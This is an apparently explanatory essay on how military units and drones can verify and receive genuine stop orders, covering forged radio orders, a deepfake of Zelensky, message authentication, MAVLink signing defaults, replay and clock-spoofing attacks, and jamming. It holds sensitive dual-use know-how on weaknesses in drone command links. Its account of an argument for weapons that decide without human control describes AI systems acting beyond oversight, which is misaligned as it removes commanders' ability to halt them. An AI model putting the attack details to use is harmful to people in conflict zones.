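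A genuine call to stop firing can sound almost identical to a forged one. In Iowa PBS's *Iowa Veteran Describes Tactics of the Enemy During the Vietnam War* (2015), a veteran remembers a captain yelling over the radio that his men were friendly and that the American artillery must stop. It stopped at once. This is one man's memory, but the reaction is understandable, because if the call is real, every shell the gunners fire while checking may kill their own side. An order to stop is therefore likely to get less scrutiny than an order to attack, which makes it attractive to forge.

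### Challenge and reply

MACV called authentication by far the most effective defence. Between people, this usually means challenge and reply. The person receiving an order reads out a few letters, and the caller must find the matching reply in a printed table that they both hold and that is replaced regularly. If the reply is two letters long, an impostor without the table has a 1 in 676 (26 × 26) chance of guessing it. Because the receiver picks a new challenge each time, an impostor can't reuse a reply he has overheard, as he could a fixed password.

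In Vietnam, a station calling itself "Limelight" asked a radio operator when the helicopters would leave in the morning, and he answered 0730. He then realized he had given the wrong time and called Limelight back to correct it, but Limelight told him it had not transmitted all night. Two days later the impostor called again with more questions. This time the operator issued a challenge, and the impostor could not answer it.

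The call back to Limelight was a second kind of check. It works because the recipient starts the new conversation and so chooses whom to contact. A runner can serve the same purpose when the radio is suspect, but he is slow.

Soldiers caught some impostors through good judgement, without any procedure. At Camp Holloway, an American base, a caller telephoned the guard bunkers to say that hot food was on its way, and asked how many men and bunkers there were. The guards thought he sounded exactly like Vega, the man in charge of their relief. But one of them interrupted to say that Vega would already know the answer, and the caller gave up.

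MACV went too far when it said that sound communications security would have defeated every attempt. Soldiers cannot read out a challenge to a man shouting "Don't shoot" across a firefight. Challenges also need time and a working two-way link, and they fail if the enemy captures the table. They would have worked poorly for the German night fighters, because one controller was speaking to many pilots, who could hardly all have challenged him in turn. Security measures can also hinder the people who depend on them. HistoryNet quotes one opinion that "Frequent changing of call signs confuses friends more effectively than enemies."

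### Messages to Iraqi officers and a fake Zelensky

An enemy can also try to stop a force without impersonating its commanders. Before and during the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the United States used e-mails, telephone calls and leaflets to urge Iraqi officers not to fight. The officers were meant to know that the messages came from the other side, so this was persuasion rather than forgery. Authentication would have made no difference, or might have helped the Americans by proving that their promises were genuine. Many Iraqi soldiers went home, but they also faced heavy bombing and a much stronger army, so it is hard to tell how much the messages contributed.

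On 16 March 2022, three weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, hackers placed a deepfake (a video made or altered with AI) on the website of the television station Ukraine 24. In it, President Volodymyr Zelensky appeared to tell Ukrainian troops to lay down their arms. A similar message ran across the bottom of the station's live broadcast, and the video spread on social media. Zelensky denied it the same day in a video of his own. No Ukrainian unit is publicly known to have obeyed.

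The fake was crude, with a head that didn't sit properly on the body, and it had other problems that better software would not have solved. Ukrainian officials had warned two weeks earlier that Russia might release this kind of video, so many viewers were expecting it. Zelensky was alive, free and able to reach the public quickly. Soldiers would also expect an order to surrender to come through their own commander, not a hacked news site. A synthetic voice that imitated a familiar officer on a unit's own radio net and asked for a ten-minute pause would be a more serious test than a president announcing the end of the war on television.

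### Which of these checks can a machine make?

A drone could do the equivalent of challenge and reply in a fraction of a second, using cryptographic codes far harder to guess than two letters. It wouldn't skip the check to save time or because the caller claimed to be a district chief. It could also wait for confirmation over a second channel if its designers had provided one. In these respects, a well-built drone should do better than the operators in MACV's examples.

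A drone would be worse than the guards at Camp Holloway at recognising a suspicious request. One guard realised that Vega had no reason to ask, because Vega already knew the answer. Programmers can add some plausibility checks, such as having a drone refuse to land in enemy territory. But they have to anticipate the trick, and each check may also block a genuine order that looks strange. The guards also had the advantage of being different people, so when one started to answer, another interrupted him. Twelve drones running the same program would all have answered or all refused.

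Later events may not reveal the mistake either. The Germans discovered the lie about Frankfurt when they saw the fires from the bombing of Kassel. But a drone that receives a false ceasefire order may detect nothing that contradicts it, because the battlefield would also be quiet in a real ceasefire.

Designers could have a drone stop first and check the order afterwards, as gunners may do when they hear that they are hitting their own side. If the order proved false, the drone would resume its mission after a short delay. This rule makes sense when a mistaken attack would be worse than a pause. It would not have helped the convoy in Ninh Thuan, which needed its air strike before it reached the ambush.

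## How can a unit tell a genuine stop order from a forged one?

A unit can recognise a genuine stop order if the order carries a number that only the holder of a secret key could have computed. The unit must also check that the order is new, or it will obey an old one that an enemy has recorded and sent again. Cryptographers solved both problems decades ago, and their solutions need little enough computation to run on a small drone, but many drones fly with the checks switched off.

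### One stop order, with a shared key and with a signature

Suppose a commander wants to send the order "Drone 7, stop". Before take-off, technicians load the same secret key, a long random number, into the control station and the drone. The station puts the key and the text of the order through a fixed formula, which gives a short number called a message authentication code, or tag. It transmits the order and the tag, but not the key. The drone puts the order and its own copy of the key through the same formula, and obeys if the result matches the tag.

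In a toy version, the key is two secret numbers, 43 and 17, each drawn at random from 0 to 100, and the number 24 stands for the stop order. The tag is the remainder after dividing 43 × 24 + 17 by 101, which is 39. If an enemy changes the order to 25, the drone computes 43 × 25 + 17, gets a remainder of 82 and rejects the tag of 39. An enemy who has seen one order and its tag can only guess the tag for another, with a 1 in 101 chance of being right. But two tagged orders would reveal the key, since 82 − 39 = 43. Practical systems therefore use a hash function, a formula that scrambles an input of any length into a number of fixed length and that nobody knows how to run backwards. One key can then protect millions of messages.

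A drone that checks orders with a shared key also holds everything needed to write them. Digital signatures avoid this by using a private key to create the signature and a matching public key to check it, as NIST's *Module-Lattice-Based Digital Signature Standard* (2024) explains. The public key need not be secret, because knowing it doesn't help anyone sign orders.

| | Shared-key code | Digital signature |
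|---|---|---|
| Control station stores | The secret key | The private key |
| Drone stores | The same secret key | The public key |
| Control station computes | A tag from the order and the secret key | A signature from the order and the private key |
| Drone checks | That its own calculation gives the same tag | That the order, signature and public key fit together |

A signature can also serve as evidence after the fighting. NIST notes that the recipient can use it to show a third party who signed a message. A log of shared-key tags would be weaker evidence in an inquiry into a broken ceasefire, because anyone with access to the drone's key could have computed the tags.

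### Counters, expiry times and challenges

Neither method detects a replay by itself. The sender has to add something that changes with each order and include it in the calculation so an enemy can't alter it.

The simplest addition is a counter. The station numbers its orders, and the drone rejects any order whose number isn't higher than the last one it accepted. Suppose the drone accepts stop order 41 at noon and resume order 42 at 12:30. At 13:00 the enemy transmits a recording of order 41. The tag is correct, but 41 is lower than 42, so the drone rejects the recording and keeps flying.

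The counter does not block a replayed order if the drone never received the original. At 14:00 the commander sends stop order 43 because civilians are crossing the target area. The enemy jams the drone's receiver and records the order elsewhere. At 16:00, when the civilians have gone and the drone is protecting friendly troops, the enemy transmits the recording. The tag is correct and 43 is higher than 42, the last number the drone accepted, so the drone obeys an order the commander meant for a situation that has ended.

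An expiry time solves this. If order 43 includes "valid until 14:05", a drone whose clock reads 16:00 will reject it. However, the drone would also reject a genuine order that jamming delayed past 14:05, so the station should keep repeating the order with a new number and expiry time. Sending a numbered routine message every second also helps, because once one arrives, the drone will reject any earlier order that was blocked.

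A drone without a reliable clock can use a challenge, as radio operators did in Vietnam. The drone sends the station a random number and accepts only an order whose authentication tag was computed using that number. This needs a two-way link, and transmitting may reveal the drone's position.

Orders to resume need the same protection, or an enemy could restart a force that its own government had just halted. Stop and resume orders should share one counter. Suppose the drone counts them separately, and the last resume order it accepted was number 12. An enemy that intercepted and blocked resume order 13 yesterday could send it today and undo a stop order that the drone had just obeyed.

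### How MAVLink signs messages

MAVLink is a message format for communication between small drones and their control stations. *Zero Trust for Multi-RAT IoT* (2026) identifies ArduPilot and PX4, which both use MAVLink, as the two dominant open-source autopilots. Version 1 of MAVLink had no authentication. Version 2 offers "message signing", which uses a shared-key authentication code rather than a digital signature.

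MAVLink's *Message Signing (Authentication)* adds 13 bytes to each signed message. One byte identifies the link, such as Wi-Fi or a telemetry radio. Six bytes hold a timestamp, which counts units of 10 microseconds since the start of 2015. The remaining six hold the tag:

tag = first 48 bits of SHA-256 (key, message, link number, timestamp)

SHA-256 is a standard hash function, and the key is 32 bytes long. There are 2⁴⁸ possible tags (about 281 trillion), 65,536 times as many as Frankel's 32-bit missile codes allowed. An enemy who sent 1,000 guesses a second would need about 9,000 years on average to find the right one. The key may be easier to guess than the tag, because MAVLink lets operators derive the key from a typed phrase. An enemy who has recorded one signed message can test likely phrases on their own computer, where the drone can't limit the number of attempts.

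The timestamp works as both a counter and a clock. The receiver rejects a message if the tag is wrong, if the timestamp is older than the last one from the same sender on the same link, or if it is more than one minute behind the receiver's own timestamp. MAVLink's *C Message Signing (mavgen)* also tells programmers to keep a single record of timestamps for all channels, so that an enemy can't capture a message on one channel and replay it on another.

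The one-minute limit would block the delayed order 43, but MAVLink's text is ambiguous about when the limit applies. The list of rejection rules applies it to every signed message, while an earlier passage mentions it only for the first message from a new sender or link. Software that followed only the earlier passage would accept the delayed order unless a newer message had already arrived on that link.

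According to PX4's *MAVLink Message Signing*, message signing is off by default, and a drone with signing switched on but no key loaded still accepts every message. Even when signing works, PX4 accepts three kinds of unsigned message: radio status reports, the positions of nearby aircraft and collision warnings. A forged collision warning might therefore divert a drone that would reject a forged stop order.

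### Unsigned links in use

On 31 March 2026 the US government listed this default as a security flaw, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. NIST's *CVE-2026-1579 Detail* (2026) states that when signing is off, anyone with access to the MAVLink connection can send any message, including one that opens a command line on the drone. CISA's *ICSA-26-090-02* (2026) lists the defence industry among the affected sectors. An enemy with a command line might not need to forge a stop order, since they could probably interfere with the software that handles stop orders.

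The version listed by the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026) has "SITL" in its name, which usually refers to software for simulated flights. PX4's general documentation gives the same default, so the problem is probably not limited to simulations.

It is harder to say how many drones fly without message signing. *Reverse Engineering and Control-Aware Security Analysis of the ArduPilot UAV Framework* (2025) describes signing as "often disabled". *When Connectivity Is Not Enough* (Sonaglio, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) explains that some operators leave it off to make drones and control stations easier to connect. These remarks describe common practice without giving counts, and armed forces may be more careful than hobbyists.

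Sonaglio and colleagues also tested what signing would change. They sent MAVLink commands from a control station to a simulated drone over a simulated 5G phone network, and assumed that an attacker had taken over one base station. 5G's radio protection ends at the base station, so the attacker could rewrite commands there. The drone went where the attacker chose while the control station showed a normal session. MAVLink's checksum didn't help, for the same reason that checksums don't help on American freight trains. Encrypting the connection beyond the base station didn't help either, because the attacker had altered the commands before they reached that connection.

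MAVLink signing blocked the altered commands. Delivery still took about 19 to 20 milliseconds, so speed is a poor reason to leave signing off. The test compared only three five-minute runs with signing and three without, and it used no real radios, but the result isn't surprising because computing one extra hash per message takes so little work.

### When the clock is wrong

The same experiment showed how signing can cause a missed stop. When the researchers set the control station's clock to 1 January 2020, the drone rejected its genuine commands. An enemy could get the same result by moving the drone's clock forward.

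An enemy could change a unit's clock by sending false satellite navigation signals, because receivers also use these signals to get the time. The MAVLink protocol specifies that drones without a clock of their own should set their timestamp this way. A false signal that turns the clock back could make an expired order look valid, and one that moves it forward could make every genuine order look expired.

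Under MAVLink's rule, a drone keeps the later of the satellite time and the timestamp in its memory. This limits how far an enemy can turn the clock back, but it also makes a jump forward last. If the enemy briefly sets the clock a day ahead, the drone will keep treating its commander's orders as a day old. The control station can recover by adopting the later timestamp from the drone's own signed messages, unless the enemy is also blocking those messages.

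The PX4 autopilot software saves its latest timestamp during an orderly shutdown, but operators usually just pull out the battery, which leaves the drone with a saved timestamp from the day technicians loaded the key. Until the drone gets the correct time again, it may accept a replayed order that was recorded after that day.

Galileo, the European satellite system, authenticates its navigation data, including the time. It broadcasts authentication tags first and usually releases the key needed to check them 30 seconds later, according to *Assessment of cryptographic approaches for a quantum-resistant Galileo OSNMA* (2023). A simpler remedy for short missions is for technicians to set the drone's internal clock before take-off and program the drone not to let satellite signals move the clock by more than a few seconds. A quartz clock with an error of 20 parts per million drifts by less than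 two seconds a day.

### What an enemy learns from a captured drone

MAVLink devices need a shared key to communicate, and PX4 keeps it in a file on a memory card, where anyone holding the card can read it. If twelve drones share a key, an enemy can take it from one wreck and send stop orders that the other eleven will accept. Encrypting the radio link may not prevent this. *Zero Trust for Multi-RAT IoT* reports that the common SiK telemetry radios use one fixed encryption key for a whole network.

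The commander can't easily replace a stolen key. PX4 accepts a new key only through a USB cable. This prevents attackers from changing the key by radio, but drones in the air have to keep using the stolen key until they land.

If each drone had its own key, an enemy who captured one could forge orders only to that drone. But a broadcast stop order would then need a separate tag for each drone. At six bytes per tag, that comes to 72 bytes for twelve drones and 6,000 bytes for a thousand. A digital signature avoids this, because each drone stores only the public key and one signature serves the whole fleet. ECDSA, a common type, takes 64 bytes, according to *A Zero-Knowledge Signature Framework for Efficient Post-Quantum Message Authentication* (2026). To forge an order, the enemy would have to get the private key from the control station, which is usually easier to guard than a drone over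 enemy territory.

### Signatures that resist quantum computers

ECDSA will have to be replaced, because a sufficiently large quantum computer could break it. Nobody is known to have built one, but weapons stay in service for decades. NSA's *The Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 and Quantum Computing FAQ* (2024) therefore specifies a signature algorithm called ML-DSA-87 for American national security systems. New purchases must comply from 1 January 2027 and almost everything else by the end of 2031. A presentation by Stern (2026) kept the 2031 date. Shared-key codes are much less exposed, and NSA considers such methods quantum-resistant if the keys are long enough.

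An ML-DSA-87 signature is 4,627 bytes long, 72 times the length of an ECDSA signature. Sending one takes 1.9 seconds on the slowest MAVLink radios, which carry 19,200 bits per second, and would take more than 12 minutes at the 50 bits per second that Allen and Levin considered for a missile abort link.

A longer signature is also easier to disrupt. A MAVLink message holds at most 255 bytes of content, so the signature would fill 19 messages, and the drone needs all of them. If each message has a 10 per cent chance of being lost, the complete signature arrives 13.5 per cent of the time (0.9¹⁹). Sonaglio and colleagues measured losses of 6 to 20 per cent when they flooded a 5G link with unwanted traffic, so a 10 per cent loss rate is realistic. The station can resend the missing messages, but this takes more time.

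Computing the signature is less of a problem. *WEPWAWET-CORE* (2026), a paper on links between small satellites, reports that a modest processor can produce the smallest type of ML-DSA signature in 0.89 milliseconds. The shorter version of Falcon, a rival method, needs only 752 bytes, but *Enc53* (2026) notes that Falcon's standard is unfinished. The NSA doesn't expect to approve Falcon because programmers seem more likely to weaken its security by mistake.

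### One-time stop tokens

A plain stop order contains so little information that it may not need a signature. Before take-off, the control station chooses a random 32-byte secret and loads only its hash into the drone. To stop the drone, the station transmits the secret, known as a stop token. The drone hashes whatever it receives and stops if the result matches the stored hash. An enemy who captures the drone finds the hash but can't work back to the secret. (Frankel's missiles would have carried the destruct code itself.)

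The token works only once, because anyone in range can copy it. It also can't carry an expiry time, so an enemy who records it while blocking the drone from receiving it can send it later. Designers could load a different hash for each hour of the mission, which would take 768 bytes for a full day, but the drone would again need a reliable clock. Each drone also needs its own set of hashes if the commander may want to stop only some of them.

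For repeated use, the drone can store the end of a hash chain, a method devised by the computer scientist Leslie Lamport. The station hashes a secret 100 times in a row and loads the 100th result into the drone. To give the first order, it transmits the 99th result. The drone hashes this once, checks that the result matches the 100th, and stores the 99th in its place. The next order uses the 98th. An enemy who intercepts these orders can't work back from them to the 97th result, which is needed to forge the next one.

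If the drone misses an order, it hashes the next one twice. *Secure Authentication of ADS-B Aircraft Communications using Retroactive Key Publication* (2019) uses the same method to recover lost keys in aircraft position broadcasts. But an enemy can also compute an earlier order from a later one. Suppose the 99th result means stop and the 98th means resume, and one drone has missed both. An enemy who picks up the 98th can compute the 99th and use it to stop that drone.

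Tying each value to a time interval closes this gap. *TBRD* (2025) describes a scheme that does this for the broadcasts drones use to identify themselves. The sender tags each message with a key from the chain and reveals the key one interval later. The receiver checks that the key was still secret when the message went out. Messages can then contain any details, but a stop order would take effect only when the key arrived. A drone could instead stop immediately and resume flying if no valid key followed, but then anyone with a transmitter could make it pause.

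| Method | Drone stores | Bytes added to an order | Can the order include details? | Can an enemy with one captured drone forge orders to the others? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAVLink signing, one key for the fleet | 32-byte secret key | 13 | Yes | Yes |
| ECDSA signature | 32-byte public key | 64 | Yes | No |
| ML-DSA-87 signature | 2,592-byte public key | 4,627 | Yes | No |
| One-time token | 32-byte hash | 32 | No | No |
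| Hash chain without timed keys | 32-byte hash | 32 | No | No |

Signatures are better for most orders. A token is a good backup when the channel is slow or heavily jammed and the commander only needs to say "stop".

### What a valid signature cannot show

A valid signature proves that someone used the private key on this exact order, but that person may be a traitor. HACMS, a project of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, produced an autopilot that accepted only authenticated and correctly formatted commands. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) points out that such a command can still do harm if the format allows it. *Enforcing MAVLink Safety & Security Properties Via Refined Multiparty Session Types* (2025) gives the example of a control station that does what a disgruntled employee wants. It proposes software that checks each message against a set of rules. This may catch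 an absurd change of course, but it would struggle to catch a traitor's stop order, because stopping on command is normal behaviour for the drone.

An intruder who gets into the control system may not need an employee's help, as the 2022 attack on the KA-SAT satellite network showed. An officer acting under threat produces the same signature as a willing one. Requiring several people to approve an order makes threats and bribery harder, but it also slows a genuine stop.

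The key holder may also be loyal but mistaken. Even if the air controllers in Ninh Thuan had been able to sign their orders, the impostor could have told them that friendly troops were in the target area, and they might have cancelled the strike with a valid order. To prevent that, the army would have had to authenticate the reports its controllers relied on as well as the orders they sent.

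## What happens when a genuine stop order is jammed?

When an enemy jams a genuine stop order, the result depends on whether the unit needs its radio link to fight. A drone that a pilot steers by radio usually crashes when the link fails, so the jamming stops it anyway. A drone that can finish its attack alone carries on, and its commander can't call it off. Jamming in Ukraine has pushed both armies towards drones of this second kind. But a short stop order is much harder to jam than the video a pilot needs, so commanders could still stop these drones if designers gave them a suitable receiver.

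### Who gains from blocking a stop order?

An enemy usually wants the opposing force to stop, but a faction that opposes a ceasefire could jam the order to a single artillery battery. If the battery keeps firing for ten minutes after the truce begins, the other side may fire back and the truce may collapse. Mutineers could also block a government's recall order to the units they control. They are harder to guard against than an outside enemy, because they may already hold the codes and may only need to switch off a receiver.

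An enemy may also want a force to keep shooting at the wrong things. *Lessons from the Jungle for the Zoo* (Sweijs, Tenenbaum and Feldhusen, 2026) reports that Russia sent decoy drones into Polish airspace in autumn 2025, and the defenders fired rockets costing $1.2 million each. An enemy using decoys gains from delaying any order to stop shooting at them. The same enemy might block an order to turn away from a school, because film of the attack would be useful propaganda.

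Accidental blocking is probably more common than any of these. Troops near the front run jammers to protect themselves from drones, and the jammers block whatever else uses the same frequencies, including their own side's signals. *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025) describes six months on a Ukrainian attack drone team. About 3 per cent of the team's flights failed because Ukrainian jammers came on without warning. Infantry with portable jammers sometimes switched them on when they heard a drone, without checking whose it was.

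### How jamming overwhelms a signal

An electronic-warfare officer quoted in The Counteroffensive's *How Elon’s satellites nearly led to Ukrainian disaster* compares jamming to shining a flashlight in someone's eyes. What matters is how strong the jamming is, compared with the genuine signal, when both reach the drone. If the antennas are similar and nothing is in the way, the ratio of jamming to signal is

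J/S = (jammer's power ÷ station's power) × (station's distance ÷ jammer's distance)²

Suppose the control station and the jammer both transmit at 10 watts, and the drone is 10 kilometres from the station and 1 kilometre from the jammer. The jamming arrives 10², or 100, times stronger than the order. Engineers call this 20 decibels (dB), because every 10 dB is a factor of ten. Distance favours the enemy, because an attacking drone flies away from its own station and often towards the jammer.

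### Why a short order is hard to jam

Between the two world wars, engineers devised a remedy for jamming called spread spectrum, according to *Hiding Information in Noise* (2015). The sender spreads the signal over a much wider band of frequencies than it needs.

In one version, the sender replaces each bit with a long secret sequence of pluses and minuses. The receiver has the same sequence, so it can flip the minuses back and add everything up. The pieces of the order then all add together, while the pieces of jamming are as likely to cancel as to add. With 100,000 pluses and minuses per bit, the order's amplitude grows 100,000-fold but the jamming's grows only about 316-fold (the square root of 100,000). The ratio of order to jamming therefore improves by a factor of 316 in amplitude, or 100,000 in power. The improvement in power is called the processing gain and equals the bandwidth divided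 by the data rate.

The table compares a 600-bit stop order with live video. Both use a 10 MHz band and need a signal 10 dB stronger than the jamming after processing gain.

| | Stop order | Live video |
|---|---|---|
| Data rate | 100 bits per second | 5 million bits per second |
| Processing gain | 100,000 (50 dB) | 2 (3 dB) |
| Margin after the 10 dB it needs | 40 dB to spare | 7 dB short |
| Range of an equally powerful jammer, with the station 10 km from the drone | 100 metres | 22 kilometres |

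A commander who has lost the video may therefore still be able to stop the drone, as long as the order has its own slow channel instead of sharing the video link. A 512-bit ECDSA signature fits within the 600 bits, leaving 88 bits for the command, its number and its expiry time.

A jammer of 1,000 watts instead of 10 would overcome this margin within 1 kilometre and block the stop order, and a drone attacking a well-defended target may have to come that close. A very strong signal can also overload the receiver before it can separate the order from the jamming. The order takes six seconds to send, during which a drone flying at 120 kilometres per hour covers 200 metres. Sending the quantum-resistant ML-DSA-87 signature would take more than six minutes. A commander without video may also not know there is a reason to stop the drone.

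Frequency hopping is another way to spread a signal, in which the sender and receiver switch channels together on a secret schedule. With 100 channels, a jammer that covers them all can put only a hundredth of its power into each, and one that stays on a single channel hits one hop in a hundred. A fast jammer may be able to detect each hop and follow it, so the hops have to be short. Some drones use a simpler method. The Vector, a German reconnaissance drone that Ukraine flies, looks for another frequency when an enemy jams the one it is using, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*.

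Directional antennas reduce jamming because they pick up signals better from one direction than from others. If an antenna pointed at a satellite is 100 times less sensitive to signals from the ground than to those from the satellite, a jammer on the ground is at a 20 dB disadvantage. The antenna helps much less against a jammer on an aircraft overhead.

### Jam-resistant orders without a shared secret

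A drone needs the secret sequence or hopping schedule to receive the order. If the whole fleet shares the same one, an enemy who captures a single drone can learn how to jam the others. A digital signature doesn't help the order get through the jamming.

Designers could give each drone its own schedule and send the order to each in turn. *Silence is Golden* (2013) describes a scheme that builds a broadcast out of one-to-one messages, sometimes with the help of relays. But a station sending six-second orders one after another would need 100 minutes to reach 1,000 drones.

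Agreeing on a new secret by radio is difficult while someone is jamming. *RIS-Jamming* (2023) calls this a circular problem, because the radios need a shared secret to hop together but can't exchange one safely until they do. Strasser and colleagues solved this with uncoordinated frequency hopping, in which the sender and receiver both hop at random and a message gets through when they happen to choose the same channel. Because the hops are random, the jammer can't predict when this will happen. With 100 channels, the sender and receiver meet on one hop in 100 on average, so an order that normally takes six seconds to send would take ten minutes or more.

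It makes sense to use this slow method only to exchange a secret and then switch to ordinary hopping. *Jamming Attacks and Anti-Jamming Strategies in Wireless Networks* (2021) describes Bluetooth schemes that do this. It also describes a broadcast method that needs no shared secret, in which devices that receive a message pass it on to others over many channels. The researchers' experiments showed a significant improvement in resistance to jamming.

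Relaying suits stop orders well, because a drone outside the jammer's range can pass the order to one inside it, and a signature prevents the relays from altering the order. But the relaying drones have to transmit, which may reveal where they are.

Two radios can also derive a shared secret key from random changes in the signal between them. *Self-Controlled Jamming Resilient Design Using Physical Layer Secret Keys* (2018) uses such keys to drive spread spectrum, but *RIS-Jamming* presents an attack that makes the two radios derive different keys.

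### Reaching all of a thousand drones

If each drone in a fleet of 1,000 has a 99 per cent chance of receiving a stop order, ten will miss it on average. If the drones' chances are independent, the probability that all 1,000 receive it is about 1 in 23,000 (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰).

Sending the order over three separate paths could cut the average number of unstopped drones from ten to 0.001. If the paths fail independently and a drone stops on an order from any of them, its chance of missing all three is 0.01³, or one in a million.

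In practice the paths are unlikely to fail independently. A jammer near a drone may overwhelm all three if they use nearby frequencies or the same antenna. If one failure in ten has a shared cause like this, 0.1 per cent of drones lose every path at once, and on average one drone in the fleet carries on. That is a thousand times as many as if the paths failed independently, and adding a fourth radio path with the same weakness would barely help. A timer set before take-off would help more because it doesn't depend on radio, though it can't respond to events.

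Identical drones can also fail together, so an average of ten drones missing each stop order could mean that all 1,000 miss one order in a hundred. The drones nearest the enemy's jammers are the most likely to miss the order, and they may be the ones about to attack.

Russia has fitted many of its longer-range drones with mesh radios, which pass messages from one drone to another. Euromaidan Press' *How Russia built a jam-proof drone force* says that an enemy has to jam all of the drones, not just a few. That may be necessary to disable the whole network, but an enemy can isolate one drone by overwhelming its receiver, however many neighbours are trying to reach it.

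### Why acknowledgements don't remove all doubt

A commander could ask every drone to confirm that it received the order. An authenticated confirmation shows that the drone received it, but silence is ambiguous because the jammer may have blocked either the order or the reply. If 99 per cent of orders and 90 per cent of replies arrive, about 109 of the 1,000 drones will be silent, although only ten of them will have missed the order.

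More messages can reduce the doubt but can't guarantee that the sender and receiver will agree. Computer scientists call this the two generals problem. Two generals camped on opposite hills will win only if they attack together, but their messengers have to cross a valley where the enemy may catch them. The first general proposes an attack at dawn but wants a reply before committing his troops. The second replies but doesn't know whether the reply arrived, so he wants an acknowledgement too, and so on.

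No number of messages is enough to guarantee a joint attack. Suppose some plan did guarantee one, and used the fewest messages of any such plan. The enemy might catch the last messenger. The general who sent him can't tell whether he arrived, so that general has to attack either way. The other general must therefore also attack without the last message, or the plan would fail. But then the last message was unnecessary, so a plan with fewer messages would have worked, which contradicts the assumption.

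A stop order is easier to carry out than a joint attack, because a drone can stop immediately without knowing whether its reply arrived. Lost messages are still a problem when two opposing batteries each want to be certain, before stopping, that the other will stop too. They are also a problem for a commander who wants all 1,000 confirmations before sending in an ambulance. The last few may never arrive, so the commander has to decide how much risk to accept.

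### Jamming losses in Ukraine

Jajcay's team flew first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers into the target while watching the drone's camera feed. The team hit the intended target on 43 per cent of its flights, and enemy jamming brought down 31 per cent. These figures come from one team, which used unencrypted analogue radios and whose commanders sometimes insisted on flights into areas where enemy jammers were almost certainly active.

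In 2024 a Ukrainian official told Reuters that most FPV drone units were hitting 30 to 50 per cent of their targets, and that new pilots were hitting as few as 10 per cent. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine rolls out dozens of AI systems to help its drones* reports that he named jamming as the main problem.

Jamming mostly causes false stops in these drones. The pilot can't order the drone to break off, but usually doesn't need to, because it crashes or misses. Both armies therefore had good reason to build drones that withstand jamming, and each method of doing so affects whether a commander can call the drone off.

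### Calling off a fibre-optic drone

A fibre-optic drone unwinds a thin glass cable that carries the video and the pilot's commands, so an enemy has no radio link to jam. It is probably the best choice for a commander who may want to stop an attack, because the pilot can see the target and steer away from it until the last moment.

Jajcay reports that the pilot can lose control of the drone if its cable snags, and that the drone can't easily circle or turn back without tangling it. Calling one off may therefore mean landing or crashing it somewhere harmless instead of bringing it home. The stop order also has to reach the pilot, perhaps over a radio that the enemy can jam. This matters especially in ambushes, where a ceasefire could begin during the hours a drone sits beside a road waiting for a vehicle to pass.

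Fibre-optic drones made up no more than 15 per cent of all drones along the line of contact, according to an officer quoted in Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026). Most units flew them 15 to 25 kilometres. Euromaidan Press puts them at 60 per cent of Russia's FPV drones in certain key sectors.

Cost may limit the use of fibre-optic drones. The price of a 50-kilometre spool of cable has risen from about $300 to $2,500, according to Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine gained the upper hand in the drone war against Russia* (2026), while a radio-controlled FPV drone can cost as little as $350. Higher cable prices make onboard guidance more attractive, even though it gives commanders less control.

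### Calling off a drone that has locked on

With onboard guidance, the pilot flies the drone near the target and marks it on the screen. The software then follows the target's image and steers the drone into the target, even if jamming cuts the link to the pilot. DroneXL (2026) describes a Ukrainian system that can lock onto targets from 1,000 metres away, including a vehicle moving at 80 kilometres per hour.

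Pilots seem to value the help. In *Ukrainian drone pilots look to AI for battlefield edge* (2025), one tells Reuters that without it his unit could not have hit what looked like a Russian tank 20 kilometres away. Trench Art argues that onboard guidance has largely solved the jamming problem Jajcay described. That may be too optimistic. Defence Matters points out that the success figures for one widely promoted module have no outside verification, and that its makers have not published how often it locks onto the wrong thing. This rate matters for stop orders because a pilot whose signal is jammed may be unable to correct a wrong lock.

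The loss of control is usually brief. At 120 kilometres per hour, a drone covers 1,000 metres in 30 seconds. Even with a clear channel, a commander would have little time to notice an error, decide to stop and send a six-second order, and gunners already fire mortar shells that they can't recall in flight.

Drones that choose their own targets can keep attacking for longer when a stop order is jammed. The Hornet, which Ukraine uses, has a range of up to 200 kilometres. George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War says it can recognise a Russian truck and select it as a target without a connection to its pilot, according to Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*. If it flew at 100 kilometres per hour, it would take 48 minutes to reach a target 80 kilometres away, and a ceasefire could begin in that time. But CSIS says that nobody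 has yet fielded a drone that can handle a whole mission by itself.

A drone that can operate without a radio link could still listen for a signal. Kyiv Post reports that one Ukrainian guidance module can abort a mission in flight. The manufacturer FLIR claims that simpler systems fly straight at the target after locking on, while its own can break off or attack again by itself. An abort decision made on board doesn't need a radio message, so jamming can't block it. But the software can react only to what its sensors detect, and a camera can't detect a ceasefire agreement between two governments.

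| Type of control | What jamming does | Can the commander call it off under jamming? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary radio | Often makes the drone crash or miss | Usually not, but the attack often fails anyway |
| Frequency-hopping radio | Blocks the link less often | Yes, while the link holds |
| Fibre-optic cable | Has no effect on the cable | Yes, if the order reaches the pilot and the cable is intact |
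| Lock-on guidance | May cut the link, but the attack continues | Before lock-on if the link holds; afterwards only if the drone still accepts orders and one gets through |
| Onboard target selection | May cut the link, but the mission continues | Only if the drone still accepts orders and one gets through |

In *Bring on the unstoppable rise of thinking war machines*, Swope (2024) argues that jamming will sometimes succeed, so human control "can never be assured" and the United States should build weapons that decide for themselves. He also expects countries with such weapons to jam more of the radio spectrum, because their weapons won't need to use it. That would make all stop orders harder to deliver, including those countries' own.

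Swope is right that nobody can guarantee a link, but his argument applies more to steering a drone than to stopping one. In the example above, the stop order can withstand jamming 50,000 times stronger than the video can. An autonomous drone could carry a small receiver that only listens for stop orders. Because the receiver wouldn't transmit, it wouldn't give away the drone's position. A powerful jammer close to the drone could still block the order, so the designers would also have to decide what the drone should do when it receives no signal.

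## Should a unit that loses contact stop or carry on?

An enemy with a jammer can halt a drone that stops when it loses contact, or keep a commander from calling off one that carries on. Designers have to decide whether they would rather risk a drone stopping when it should carry on or carrying on when it should stop. That depends on how much harm each mistake would do and how often commanders send stop orders.

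### Fail-safe and fail-operational design

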